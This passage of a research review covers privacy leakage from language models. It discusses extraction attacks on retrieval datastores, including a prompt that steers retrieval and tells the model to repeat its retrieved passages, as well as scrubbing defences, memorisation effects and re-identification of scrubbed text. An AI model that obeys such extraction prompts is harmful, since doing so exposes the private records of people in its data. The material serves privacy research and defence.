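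For the targeted attack, they prompted the model with phrases that often come before an identifier, such as "Please call us at". They generated 10,000 continuations and ranked them by how much more predictable each was to the attacked model than to a model that had never seen the emails. Then they counted the real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses in the top 1,000. Unlike Huang, Shao and Chang's earlier study of email addresses, this one did not require the model to match an address to its owner.

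The untargeted attack used random web text as prompts, generated 100,000 continuations, and kept the top 5,000. A passage counted as recovered if it scored above 0.5 against a real email on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Model | Perplexity | Identifiers extracted | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
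| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public GPT-2 with the emails in a store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the emails in a store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Adding the store to the fine-tuned model nearly doubled the number of identifiers it leaked. Huang and colleagues also conclude that a private store is riskier than private fine-tuning. The evidence for that is weaker, since the store alone leaked seven more identifiers than fine-tuning alone but 29 fewer passages. The emails contain about 3,800 distinct identifiers of these three types, so even the model that leaked the most revealed only 1.4% of them in this attack.

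Raising either λ or the number of neighbours improved perplexity, but raising λ also increased the leakage of identifiers. Using more neighbours reduced it, because each private neighbour then counts for less. In the invented example, the phone number would have a probability of 0.31 if the program looked up only the nearest neighbour, compared with 0.21 for three.

### Which encoder has to be scrubbed

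Huang and colleagues then scrubbed the store in three ways, replacing each identifier with an end-of-document marker, a fixed dummy value, or a random public value of the same type, such as a phone number from the web. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the scrubbed emails to get a scrubbed encoder.

The keys and queries can have different encoders, so the experiments tested scrubbing both or only one. The table gives the perplexity of each combination, with the number of extracted identifiers in brackets.

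| Replacement | Both encoders scrubbed | Only the query encoder scrubbed | Only the key encoder scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-document marker | 16.83 (0) | 16.24 (0) | 16.32 (16) |
| Dummy value | 16.51 (0) | 16.29 (0) | 16.16 (22) |
| Random public value | 16.38 (0) | 16.29 (1) | 16.20 (23) |

With both encoders scrubbed, the attack extracted nothing, and perplexity rose by at most 0.71 from the unscrubbed 16.12. That increase is small compared with the 4.5 points by which the store had lowered the fine-tuned model's perplexity. Identifiers of these three types make up little of the text, so removing them preserves most of the store's usefulness.

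Leaving the query encoder unscrubbed leaks 16 to 23 identifiers because that encoder is also the language model that supplies p_LM. It memorised identifiers during fine-tuning and can still produce them when the store no longer contains any. The key encoder only determines where each entry sits in the store, and its own predictions never reach the user, so almost nothing it has memorised can leak.

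A developer can therefore fine-tune the key encoder on the original emails and only the query encoder on scrubbed ones. This recovers 0.59 of the 0.71 points lost by replacing sensitive text with the end-of-document marker, but only 0.09 of the 0.26 lost by replacing it with random public values. Separate encoders are most useful when the replacement is crude. With realistic replacements, scrubbing everything is simpler and performs almost as well.

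These zeros have the same weakness as those of Lukas and colleagues, because the experiment used the same patterns to scrub the text and to count the leaks. The test also left out names, street addresses and anything else without a regular form, and GPT-2 is small and old. The test shows that scrubbing a datastore works for strings that a pattern can find, provided the developer also scrubs the training data of the model that writes the answer.

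### Recovering whole passages

Scrubbing gives little protection against untargeted attacks, because no detector can mark every passage that a company wants to keep private. For example, an email about a planned merger is still sensitive without its phone numbers. Huang and colleagues instead tried replacing some or all of the private text with public text from Wikipedia.

| Store used with the fine-tuned model | Perplexity | Passages recovered |
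|---|---|---|
| All the private emails | 16.12 | 656 |
| All the public text and all the private emails | 19.02 | 632 |
| All the public text and 50,000 private examples | 19.16 | 617 |
| Public text only | 21.46 | 561 |
| No store | 20.63 | 620 |

Removing every email from the store prevented only 14.5% of the recoveries, since the fine-tuned model had itself memorised many of the recovered items. The model also performed worse than it did with no store. The remaining Wikipedia text was little help in predicting how emails continue, but it always had some influence because the lowest λ tested was 0.1.

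Other experiments with the public store used different encoders. Fine-tuning the key encoder on the emails plus a little public text, and the query encoder on the emails alone, reduced the recoveries to 498, 24.1% below the original 656. Perplexity was 21.43. The paper's conclusion gives 21.12, but that figure belongs to another combination.

Using an unmodified public GPT-2 as the query encoder and a privately fine-tuned key encoder cut recoveries by 91.8%, to 54. Perplexity was 31.57, worse than the 30.28 of public GPT-2 on its own, which leaked nothing, so a developer would do better to leave the private data out altogether. Huang and colleagues describe the loss in performance as slight, but they call these methods preliminary and the problem unsolved.

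### Passages in the prompt

Most systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead. The program splits documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's and pastes their text into the prompt. The language model can then copy whole passages into its answer.

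An attacker can exploit this with a two-part prompt. One part steers the search, for example by naming a disease, and the other tells the model to repeat everything it was given. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Good and The Bad* that such systems can leak their private documents. They also found that retrieval can reduce leakage of the model's own training data, so moving private text from training to a datastore can reduce the risk of leaks from training but creates a risk of leaks from the datastore.

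Putting retrieved passages in the prompt appears to leak much more than using a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up single tokens. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) attacked both designs, using GPT-2 and the Enron emails. The nearest-neighbour model leaked 13 identifiers, all web addresses. The system with passages in its prompt leaked 217, including 125 phone numbers.

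### Scrubbing documents before indexing

Scrubbing the documents before the embedding model reads them protects against users who attack the system and anyone who gets into the datastore. But it also changes the vectors, so the search may return different passages. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, measured this with questions to doctors and questions about Enron emails. They compared the original documents with two scrubbed versions. In one, they replaced every detected item with a general description, such as "a certain age", and in the other they replaced only some of the items.

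| | Original | Every item replaced | Some items replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: overlap with the doctor's real reply (BLEU) | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Medical: same top passage retrieved | 100% | 43% | 72% |
| Enron: overlap with the correct answer (BLEU) | 0.559 | 0.230 | 0.364 |
| Enron: overlap among the top five passages | 100% | 46% | 74% |

These results are for one of three embedding models, and the other two gave similar ones. In one example from the medical data, a man asks whether three named products would help him and his wife conceive. After full replacement, he asks about "a medication / a medication / a medication", and the doctor recommends "a medication" where the original said folic acid, so the passage can't help another patient with the same question.

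The lower score on the emails is partly what a company would want, because some of the questions presumably ask for the names and dates that scrubbing was meant to remove.

The selective method scores each item by taking its privacy risk and subtracting 0.5 times its relevance to the document's topic and 0.4 times how much removing the item changes the document's meaning. To estimate privacy risk, a model trained on 200 labelled samples rates the whole text with and without the item. The program replaces items whose score is above a threshold set for each collection. In the example, this removed the man's age and sex but kept the products.

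Selective replacement preserved retrieval much better than full replacement, though the medical answers barely improved. An attack's leakage rate fell from 0.23 to 0.17 on the medical questions and from 0.63 to 0.33 on the emails, so the attack still extracted much of the private information. Zhu and colleagues do not report the leakage for full replacement, so we cannot tell how much privacy the selective method gives up. They also counted only items that their detector had found, and a manual check showed that it missed some. The scoring has a further risk, because a detail such as Keller's museum job can both identify the person and make the document easy to find.

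### A support desk in Romania

Masking does not always make answers worse. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for the technical staff of a Romanian agency that funds rural development. The assistant searches 15,073 resolved support tickets and drafts database corrections, which a technician reviews and runs. Before the tickets were indexed, a program replaced usernames, tax codes, project codes and similar items with placeholders that show each item's type. The program's second pass made 64,701 replacements, in 81% of the tickets.

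After that pass, the assistant met 23 of 27 automatic checks, up from 20. With the unscrubbed tickets in its prompt, the model had sometimes copied a previous beneficiary's ID number into a new correction. With placeholders, it wrote a template for the technician to fill in. The gain is small, and a configuration error was cutting off the start of long prompts at the time. But the explanation is plausible, and the newly met checks were the ones about drafting corrections. Here the identifiers in old tickets made answers to new ones worse, unlike the drug names in the medical test.

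The program reported no remaining items of the types it looked for. The assistant still reproduced a technician's full name in response to a test question, because the dictionary of usernames did not include the full names that appeared in ordinary prose. Mușetoiu collected 523 full names from email headers and log fields, masked them, and added an automatic check that no answer contains any of them.

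The scrubber also removed too much. Two common Romanian words had entered the dictionary because they appeared in log fields that usually contain usernames. The scrubber masked them throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed. Mușetoiu now excludes any supposed username that occurs in more than 1,000 tickets.

### Scrubbing after retrieval

A developer can instead leave the datastore unchanged and scrub the model's answer. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compared the two approaches on 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. The researchers had GPT-4o mini summarise each document and compared the result with a summary of the original. They also had it list the private details in each document, then score from 0 to 100 how many of the real details appeared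 in the scrubbed list. The table shows the results for deleting the spans that Presidio found.

| Store scrubbed → answer scrubbed | News | Emails | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as the original summary (ROUGE-L) | 0.47 → 0.93 | 0.33 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.96 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Leakage score | 8 → 23 | 31 → 38 | 40 → 57 |

The wording score exaggerates how much more of the summary survives when the answer is scrubbed instead of the document. A scrubbed answer is the original summary with some words missing, so it is bound to match closely, whereas a summary of a scrubbed document is a new text. The two approaches' scores for meaning differ by at most 0.05.

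The leakage scores are also doubtful. On the news articles, replacing spans in the store with typed placeholders scored 36, while deleting the same spans scored 8. The gap is probably due to the scoring instructions, which tell the model to include placeholders among the private items, rather than to real details left in the text. With surrogates, scrubbing the answer leaked less than scrubbing the store in all three collections, so the experiment does not show that one place is always safer. It also doesn't measure how scrubbing affects search, because Bodea and colleagues told the system which document to retrieve.

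*SD-RAG*, a method from 2026, scrubs the retrieved passages before the model answers. This keeps the search accurate, but an attacker can supply the scrubbed detail in the question. In the paper's example, an attacker asks what misdemeanor John Doe committed, and the system answers, "A man did not pay for his parking spot." Although the answer doesn't name Doe, the attacker learns what he did. Scrubbing the name before indexing would make this harder, because searching for "John Doe" would no longer lead to the right document.

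Scrubbing retrieved documents before they reach the language model can also keep private details from the company that runs the model, which scrubbing only the final answer can't do. The method in *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026) replaces sensitive items with aliases in both the user's question and the retrieved documents before sending them to the model.

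### Synthetic stores

Another option is to replace the real documents with synthetic ones that keep their useful content. In *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues do this in two stages. First, a language model extracts the main points of each document, such as symptoms and treatment, and writes a new document from them. Then a second model compares the new document with the original and lists any privacy problems, and a third rewrites it until the second finds none.

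This can remove details that a span detector would leave. One patient's record mentioned an age of 25, five years of marriage, an ectopic pregnancy and the removal of the right fallopian tube. The first stage dropped the length of the marriage but kept the age, and the second blurred the remaining details. The text still had enough detail for a doctor to give advice.

The synthetic store stopped nearly all the leaks in the researchers' attacks. They inserted identifiers from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text and attacked the system with 250 prompts. With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, the attack extracted 167 identifiers from the original store, 28 from a simple paraphrase of it and none from the synthetic version. Seven prompts still made the system with the synthetic store produce at least ten consecutive tokens of original text.

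These experiments give only limited evidence that a synthetic store preserves answer quality. On medical questions, overlap with the doctor's real reply was 0.113 with the synthetic store, 0.085 with the original and 0.081 with no store. The original documents hardly helped, so this test could not have revealed much loss from replacing them. Retrieval did help with general-knowledge questions, where the synthetic store scored about as well as the original on two sets and somewhat worse on two others. The private details in that test were phone numbers and addresses added to encyclopaedia text, and no question depended on them.

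Generating the synthetic documents cost about $0.003 each, or roughly $630 for the 200,000 medical conversations, but the method sent the original documents to OpenAI's models. When Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3 8B, which a hospital could run itself, for the first stage, the answers were worse than with no retrieval. Current open models would probably do better. The system also searches the original documents and then substitutes the synthetic versions, so the operator still has to protect an index of the originals. The method has no formal privacy guarantee.

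### Changing the search instead of the text

Yao and colleagues leave the text unchanged and alter the vectors. They multiply every document and query vector by the same secret random matrix, which shortens each vector to 100 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between them. The search then often returns something similar to the best match rather than the best match itself.

In the Enron test, this reduced the leaks from 13 to 0 in the nearest-neighbour model and from 217 to 3 in the system that puts retrieved passages in the prompt. The loss in answer accuracy depended heavily on the language model. With court cases in the prompt, the answer score (F1) fell from 97.3 to 95.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model, but from 97.2 to 66.7 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

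They also tested attacks that try to recover whole passages over many rounds of questions. The share recovered fell from 60% to 3% in one attack and from 75% to 0% in another. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model with no datastore scored 30% and 37%. The passages come from Wikipedia, which the model had probably seen in training.

In one of these attacks, the protected system correctly answered which of two film directors was born first but gave false birth dates for both. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stayed hidden, but a user who needed the dates would have been misled. The passage that replaces the best match may also be another person's real record. The stored documents are unchanged, so anyone who copies the store gets all of them.

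## Experiments on how removing some records affects the others

Removing some people's details from training data can expose other people's. In the main experiment on language models, researchers deleted every email address that a model had output and retrained it, and the new model output addresses that the first one had not. But adding addresses to the data also made the existing ones leak more, so removing most addresses at once probably protects the few that remain.

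Scrubbing some names can change how often a model repeats the names that the scrubber missed. Training adjusts a single set of weights to fit all the records together, so what a model learns about one person depends partly on who else is in the data.

### The onion effect in image classifiers

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied models that sort small photographs into categories. They used membership inference, the attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of a collection of 50,000 images and calculated how often the attack was right about each image. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled, and repeated the process with the other 45,000.

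They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data. It then correctly identified 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer ones. Removing the exposed images should therefore have cut the attack's success by a factor of 15, but after retraining it identified 0.6% of the remaining images. Some images that had been safe became exposed once the others were removed, which they compare to peeling a layer off an onion and uncovering another.

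The smaller size of the collection does not explain this, because removing 5,000 random images changed almost nothing. Removal also does not seem to work by freeing up room in the model to memorise other images, because the remaining images were just as exposed when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another collection. They also ruled out measurement noise and duplicate images.

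The effect was local. For ten of the images that became much more exposed, removing 25 carefully chosen others produced more than half of the increase. Carlini and colleagues conclude that each of the ten had been less exposed because the dataset contained a few similar but even more unusual images. Something similar could happen with medical notes. If a hospital has two patients with the same rare disease and deletes one patient's notes, the other's become the only ones of their kind.

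### Removing addresses from GPT-2's training data

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested whether the onion effect also occurs when a language model leaks text. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. Before fine-tuning, they checked that the model did not produce any of the addresses.

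To attack the model, they gave it 25,000 prompts, each consisting of ten tokens of random web text. The model wrote 256 tokens after each prompt, and a program searched the output for addresses from the training data. For the removal experiment, the model always chose the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. The experiment went as follows:

1. Collect the addresses that the model reveals.
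2. Delete them from the training data.
3. Fine-tune the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining text.
4. Repeat the attack with the same prompts.

The first update stopped the leaks of the deleted addresses, but the retrained model leaked new ones. Further rounds exposed more, until the attack found nothing new after the fourth update. The remaining addresses may still have been extractable, because in other tests, choosing randomly among the 40 most likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one extracted up to 800 times as many addresses from the same prompts.

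The newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking in the original model, which had lower perplexity on them than on addresses that never leaked.

Greedy decoding may explain part of the effect, because it outputs only the most likely token at each step. In this invented example, two addresses are possible continuations of the same prompt, and each counts as a single token. "Other words" covers many continuations that are each unlikely.

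| Probability of each continuation | Full data | Address A deleted | Address A replaced by [EMAIL] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Address B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| [EMAIL] | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Other words | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

With the full data, greedy decoding always produces address A. Once A is removed from the data, it always produces B, although the model has learned nothing more about B. If the scrubber leaves a placeholder in A's position, greedy decoding might produce the placeholder instead of B. Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses, so their experiment does not test this.

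*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces the forgetting of repeated passages to other training text that pushes the model's weights in a conflicting direction. Removing that other text could therefore make the model less likely to forget the repeated passages, though the paper's evidence comes from observing ordinary training, not from deletion experiments.

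### Random removal and the control for chance

Borkar and colleagues also deleted a random 10% of the addresses, whether or not they had leaked, and again the retrained model leaked new ones. This result and that of the image experiment, where random removal made almost no difference to the attack's overall success, can both hold because a model can leak different addresses without leaking more in total.

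Two training runs on identical data can also produce slightly different models, because calculations on graphics processors vary. To check whether this explained the new leaks, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than the models trained on unchanged data. It is unclear whether "unique" addresses are all the addresses a model revealed or only those the other models did not reveal.

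The control is weaker than it seems, because the copies used the same text in the same order. The researchers joined all the articles and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens, so deleting an address would shift all the text after it into different blocks. That shift alone might change which addresses the model memorises. Replacing each deleted address with harmless text of the same length would have been a better test. The experiment shows that retraining after a removal can expose people who seemed safe, but it is less convincing evidence that the deleted addresses had been protecting them.

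### Adding addresses makes existing ones leak more

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another 10%, up to the full set. They used the same prompts for every model, and this time they compared greedy decoding with random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens.

With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Doubling the number of addresses multiplied the leaks by about five, so the average address became about 2.5 times as likely to leak. With greedy decoding, the total also rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

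Those totals include the newly added addresses. To isolate the effect on existing ones, Borkar and colleagues tracked the same addresses from model to model. The largest increase was for the first 10%. The model trained on the full set revealed about 7.5 times as many of those addresses as the model trained on that 10% alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the old ones. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same ten models.

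A likely reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, which gives it more chances to produce an old one. New addresses may also share a first name or company domain with old ones, which would give the model more training on those parts.

The experiment is encouraging for scrubbing, since training on half as many addresses reduced the leaks by 80%. This result is compatible with the removal experiment because removing many addresses can lower the average risk even if a few people become more exposed.

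### Assisted memorisation

A model can also start to reveal an address long after training on it. Borkar and colleagues tested models after every tenth of their training. They call it assisted memorisation when a model does not reveal an address at the first test after training on it, but does at a later one. In their experiments, this accounted for up to a third of memorisation. It also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and was less common in smaller versions of GPT-2.

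The text a model trains on after an address seems to affect whether the address becomes extractable. The researchers took four of these addresses and repeated the training between each address's first appearance and the point where it had become extractable, using different text each time. The address became extractable in only 36% of the attempts.

To find the kind of text responsible, they took 177 such addresses, deleted later training text that contained matching names, and retrained the model from the previous test point. All but 10 of the addresses could no longer be extracted. For example, an address for Maria Keller might leak only after the model trains on text about other people called Keller.

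The intervention probably had a real effect, but the figure of 10 out of 177 overstates it. In the earlier test, changing the text without targeting any names also prevented the leak in 64% of attempts, compared with 94% here. The comparison is rough because the 64% comes from only four addresses.

A simple statistical model supports the same explanation. It distinguished addresses that leaked late from others with the same first name that never leaked, finding 87% of the late leaks with 94% precision. The most useful predictor was how many two-token sequences an address shared with the text since the previous test.

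*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that further fine-tuning can restore associations that a model has apparently forgotten. Fine-tuning raised the share of Enron addresses that one model could match to their owners from 42% to 63%, but the same fine-tuning did not improve the results of a model that had never been trained on those addresses.

A company that fine-tunes a model therefore has a reason to scrub its own data even if nobody in that data needs protection, because names in the new text could help the model reveal people from its earlier training data. The intervention on the 177 addresses was a form of scrubbing, and it mostly worked.

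### Removing the riskiest tenth

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using measurements from the model before fine-tuning. One measurement was how much a single training step on a sequence improved the model's prediction of it. They then removed the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced its next 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50.

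The last column of the table roughly estimates what would have happened if removal had no effect on the remaining sequences. The estimate is based on a separate test, in which the classifier placed 86% of the memorised sequences from computer code and 37% of those from chatbot conversations in its top 10%.

| Share memorised | Full data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
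| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% | 0.6% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% | 3.4% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% | 0.004% |
| General web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | almost 0% |

Targeted removal lowered memorisation in all five collections and barely affected the models' performance. Only the code had more memorised text left than expected. That could be an onion effect, but the separate test used code with a lower rate of memorisation (about 2%). The classifier may therefore have missed more in this experiment. Removal worked slightly better than expected on the conversations. The experiment measured only totals, so it cannot show whether the model memorised some sequences that it would otherwise have forgotten. Most of the memorised text was probably boilerplate, such as cookie notices and standard code,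 rather than personal information.

The same study found that memorised sequences tend to resemble other text in the collection. In one group of chatbot conversations, the eight-token phrases in a typical memorised sequence occurred 5,100 times elsewhere in the data, compared with 105 times for sequences that were equally easy for the model to learn but were not memorised.

This suggests that similar records can hide a record from membership inference, because the model would behave much the same without it, but can also help the model reproduce that record in an extraction attack. Removing similar records could therefore make a person's presence in the data easier to detect and their details harder to extract.

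Later work on membership inference fits the first half of this. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, removed images from four collections and retrained an image classifier. The share of the remaining images that an attack correctly recognised as training data rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures include only correct recognitions, so part of the increase might come from the attack flagging more images overall, whether or not they were training data.

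This study and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) both found that attackers learn more about the remaining records if they can query the models from before and after the removal. A developer who retrains a model on better-scrubbed text should therefore withdraw the old version, which may also reveal the details that the new scrub removed.

### What happens to the names a scrubber misses

These results are most worrying for a company that removes details only after they leak. If its testers extract 50 addresses and it deletes only those 50 from the training data, the retrained model may reveal others. Passing the same test would not show that the remaining addresses are safe.

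A scrubber removes nearly every address it recognises, including most of those that resemble the ones it misses. Borkar and colleagues did not test such thorough removal. Their removal experiments left most of the addresses in place, so those experiments do not show that thorough scrubbing increases total leakage. The experiment with added addresses suggests the opposite, as do the large reductions in leakage when researchers scrubbed whole training sets.

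The risk to a particular person is harder to predict. Suppose the detector always misses someone's unusual surname. That person might be safer, because the model now rarely writes names, or more exposed, because theirs is one of the few real names left among the placeholders. Testing a model trained on the unscrubbed text cannot show which is true. A developer could get a better estimate by adding invented names and addresses to the text after scrubbing, training the model, and counting how many it reveals.

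## Attempts to identify people in text that has been scrubbed

The details that remain in scrubbed text can identify people. In one test, after a commercial tool had removed the identifiers, attackers who knew three facts about a person found the right record about 80% of the time. Attacks on court decisions and hospital letters have been much less successful, mainly because the attackers had too little other text to compare with these documents.

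### How linking works

Linking means using a few known facts about a person to find that person's record, and then reading the rest of it. Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 scrubbed records, including this invented one:

> [NAME], a woman in her fifties, fainted at choir practice in [PLACE] on [DATE]. She keeps bees and gave up the cello last year because of wrist pain. She has hepatitis B and drinks a bottle of wine a day.

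The record no longer contains direct identifiers, but a neighbour who knows that Maria Keller sings in a choir, keeps bees and used to play the cello can look for a record that mentions all three and learn about her hepatitis and her drinking.

Suppose each of these facts fits one person in 100, independently of the others. About 100 records would then mention a choir, and about one would mention both a choir and bees. The chance that any other patient's record mentions all three is only 1%, so if Keller is one of the patients, the neighbour can be almost certain that a record mentioning all three is hers.

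If the neighbour doesn't know whether Keller is in the collection, the match is much weaker evidence. Suppose the patients are a random 1% of the region's population. The collection then has a 1% chance of including Keller and a 1% chance of including somebody else who fits, so a matching record is as likely to be the other person's as hers.

### Exam patients and chatbot users

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how well linking works on two collections of text. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a description of a patient. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The test had four steps:

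1. A language model splits each original record into single claims, such as that the patient does not finish her sentences.
2. The researchers pick three of the claims at random and reword them. These are the facts the attacker knows.
3. A search program looks for each fact in the scrubbed records and chooses the record that matches the most facts.
4. A language model compares every claim in the original with the chosen record. A claim scores 0 if the record contains the same information, 0.5 if it contains something similar, and 1 if it contains neither.

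The average is the semantic distance, and a higher distance means better privacy. To measure usefulness, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answer the exam questions using the scrubbed patient descriptions.

The researchers tested four ways of editing the records. The first uses the detector from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to replace identifiers with asterisks. The second has GPT-4o make personal details more general and then paraphrase the text. The third, iterative anonymisation, has a language model rewrite the text over several rounds. The fourth detects personal disclosures and makes them vaguer. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the original records and had it write synthetic ones, with and without differential privacy.

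| | Distance, MedQA | Right record found, MedQA | Exam accuracy | Distance, WildChat | Right record found, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.15 | 92% | 69% | 0.15 | 97% |
| Azure | 0.26 | 79% | 67% | 0.26 | 82% |
| Generalise and paraphrase | 0.33 | 70% | 67% | 0.38 | 74% |
| Iterative anonymisation | 0.53 | 54% | 62% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Vaguer disclosures | 0.55 | 55% | 62% | 0.29 | 82% |
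| Synthetic | 0.52 | – | 61% | 0.83 | – |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 0.90 | – | 42% | 0.88 | – |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 0.92 | – | 41% | 0.88 | – |
| No patient description | – | – | 44% | – | – |

MedQA text scrubbed with Azure's tool scored 0.99 out of 1 for privacy when Xin and colleagues counted only the identifiers that Azure's own detector recognises. The attacker could still find the right record in 79% of cases.

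### What a score of 0.26 means

Xin and colleagues take Azure's score of 0.26 to mean that 74% of the information is still available. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the original text scores 0.15 rather than 0. The search chose the wrong record for 8% of the original descriptions, which can account for at most 0.08 of the 0.15. The rest must come from the language model's scoring.

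The three facts the attacker starts with score 0.80 on MedQA and 0.65 on WildChat without any released records. The MedQA score can therefore range from 0.15, when the records are released unscrubbed, to 0.80, when the release adds nothing to what the attacker knows. Azure's tool raised the score by 0.11 out of a possible 0.65, so it prevented about a sixth of what the attacker could have learned on MedQA. On WildChat, it prevented about a fifth.

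Most of what remained was medical information, such as symptoms and test results, so exam accuracy hardly fell. The text still leaks private information because the attacker can tell whose symptoms they are.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Xin and colleagues found that, for the records with the best privacy scores, the search had usually failed to find the correct match. Other records leaked completely. An average score of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that about half of each patient's information is safe.

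Synthetic text with differential privacy protected the records best, but a model given this text answered fewer exam questions correctly than one given no patient description. The text often contradicted itself. For example, it described one synthetic patient as in good general health, with no abnormalities on examination, but with tenderness throughout the back and limbs and a growth in the abdomen.

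The added noise probably kept GPT-2 from learning much about the patients, which would explain the good privacy scores at an ε of 1,024. The formal guarantee can't explain them, because an ε that large limits nothing in practice. Xin and colleagues note that they tested only one method of this kind and that better ones may lose less.

The result for ordinary synthetic text is less clear. In one of the paper's examples, the original patient is 34 and the linked synthetic patient is 26, but both are pregnant for the first time and have similar abnormal blood results. The paper counts the pregnancy as a leak, although the attacker already knew two of the blood results and a doctor could probably have guessed the pregnancy from them. The 61% accuracy may also be too high, because GPT-2 received each exam question and its answer before writing the patient description.

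### Would a real attacker know these facts?

Exam writers invented the patients in MedQA and chose their details to point to a diagnosis, which may make these patients easier to tell apart than real ones. The results were similar on WildChat, which contains real conversations.

A more serious objection to both collections is that the attacker's facts come from the record itself. In one example, the attacker knows that a patient's pulmonary artery pressure was 30 mm Hg, which a neighbour would be unlikely to know. Rewording changes how a fact is expressed, but a real acquaintance would also misremember some facts and know others that the record doesn't mention. The attacker also already knows that the person is in the collection.

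Another test in the paper partly answers this objection. The first three claims in a MedQA record are usually the patient's age, sex and main complaint, which an acquaintance might well know. With those facts, the attacker found the right record in 62% of cases after Azure's scrubbing and in 39% after iterative anonymisation. These rates are lower than with random facts but still high.

Real hospital letters may be harder to link. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tried to link people in German discharge letters by comparing the words around them with other documents about the same people. This worked in only 2.73% of cases, even on unmodified text. More than half of the people appeared in only one document, so there was nothing to compare, and the letters describe everyone in much the same words. The attack used no personal knowledge of the patients, so the result doesn't show whether someone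 who knows them, such as a neighbour, could identify them.

### Restoring the missing words

Another kind of attack tries to recover what the scrubber removed. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) gave a language model masked documents and passages from a collection of background texts, and had it fill each gap. They used Wikipedia biographies, the hand-labelled court cases of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, and synthetic clinical notes.

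The table shows how many gaps a small fine-tuned model filled with exactly the right words. Each row uses the background texts from the row above, plus more.

| Background texts | Biographies | Court cases | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General information | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Originals of the other documents | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Original of the same document | 80% | 66% | 91% |

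According to the paper's summary, attackers can recover up to 80% of the removed spans, but only if the original document is among the background texts. The model then mostly has to find the right passage and copy it. This is a danger for a court case published in full elsewhere, but not for a private medical note.

When the attack had general information but not the original text, the model restored 12% of the quasi-identifiers in the court cases and less than 1% of the direct identifiers. Even these figures may be too high. The general information included three articles about each case, which a language model had written for the experiment, and the attacking models may have seen the public court cases in training.

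Charpentier and Lison also tested whether the restored words helped identify the person. A second model read each court case and ranked the 127 people in the test. It put the right person in its top ten for 28% of the masked cases, compared with 8% for random guessing. Filling in the masked words using general information raised this only to 32%. Most of what the attacker learned therefore came from text the annotators left unmasked.

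*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), a later paper by the same two researchers, improved the attack by using a model that reasons at length before answering and by combining the guesses from several runs that filled the gaps in different orders. The order can matter because a correct guess about a city may help the model guess the name of a court, while a wrong one may mislead it.

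| Court-case gaps filled exactly | General information | Original available |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one pass from top to bottom | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Reasoning model, combined guesses | 15.3% | 57.2% |
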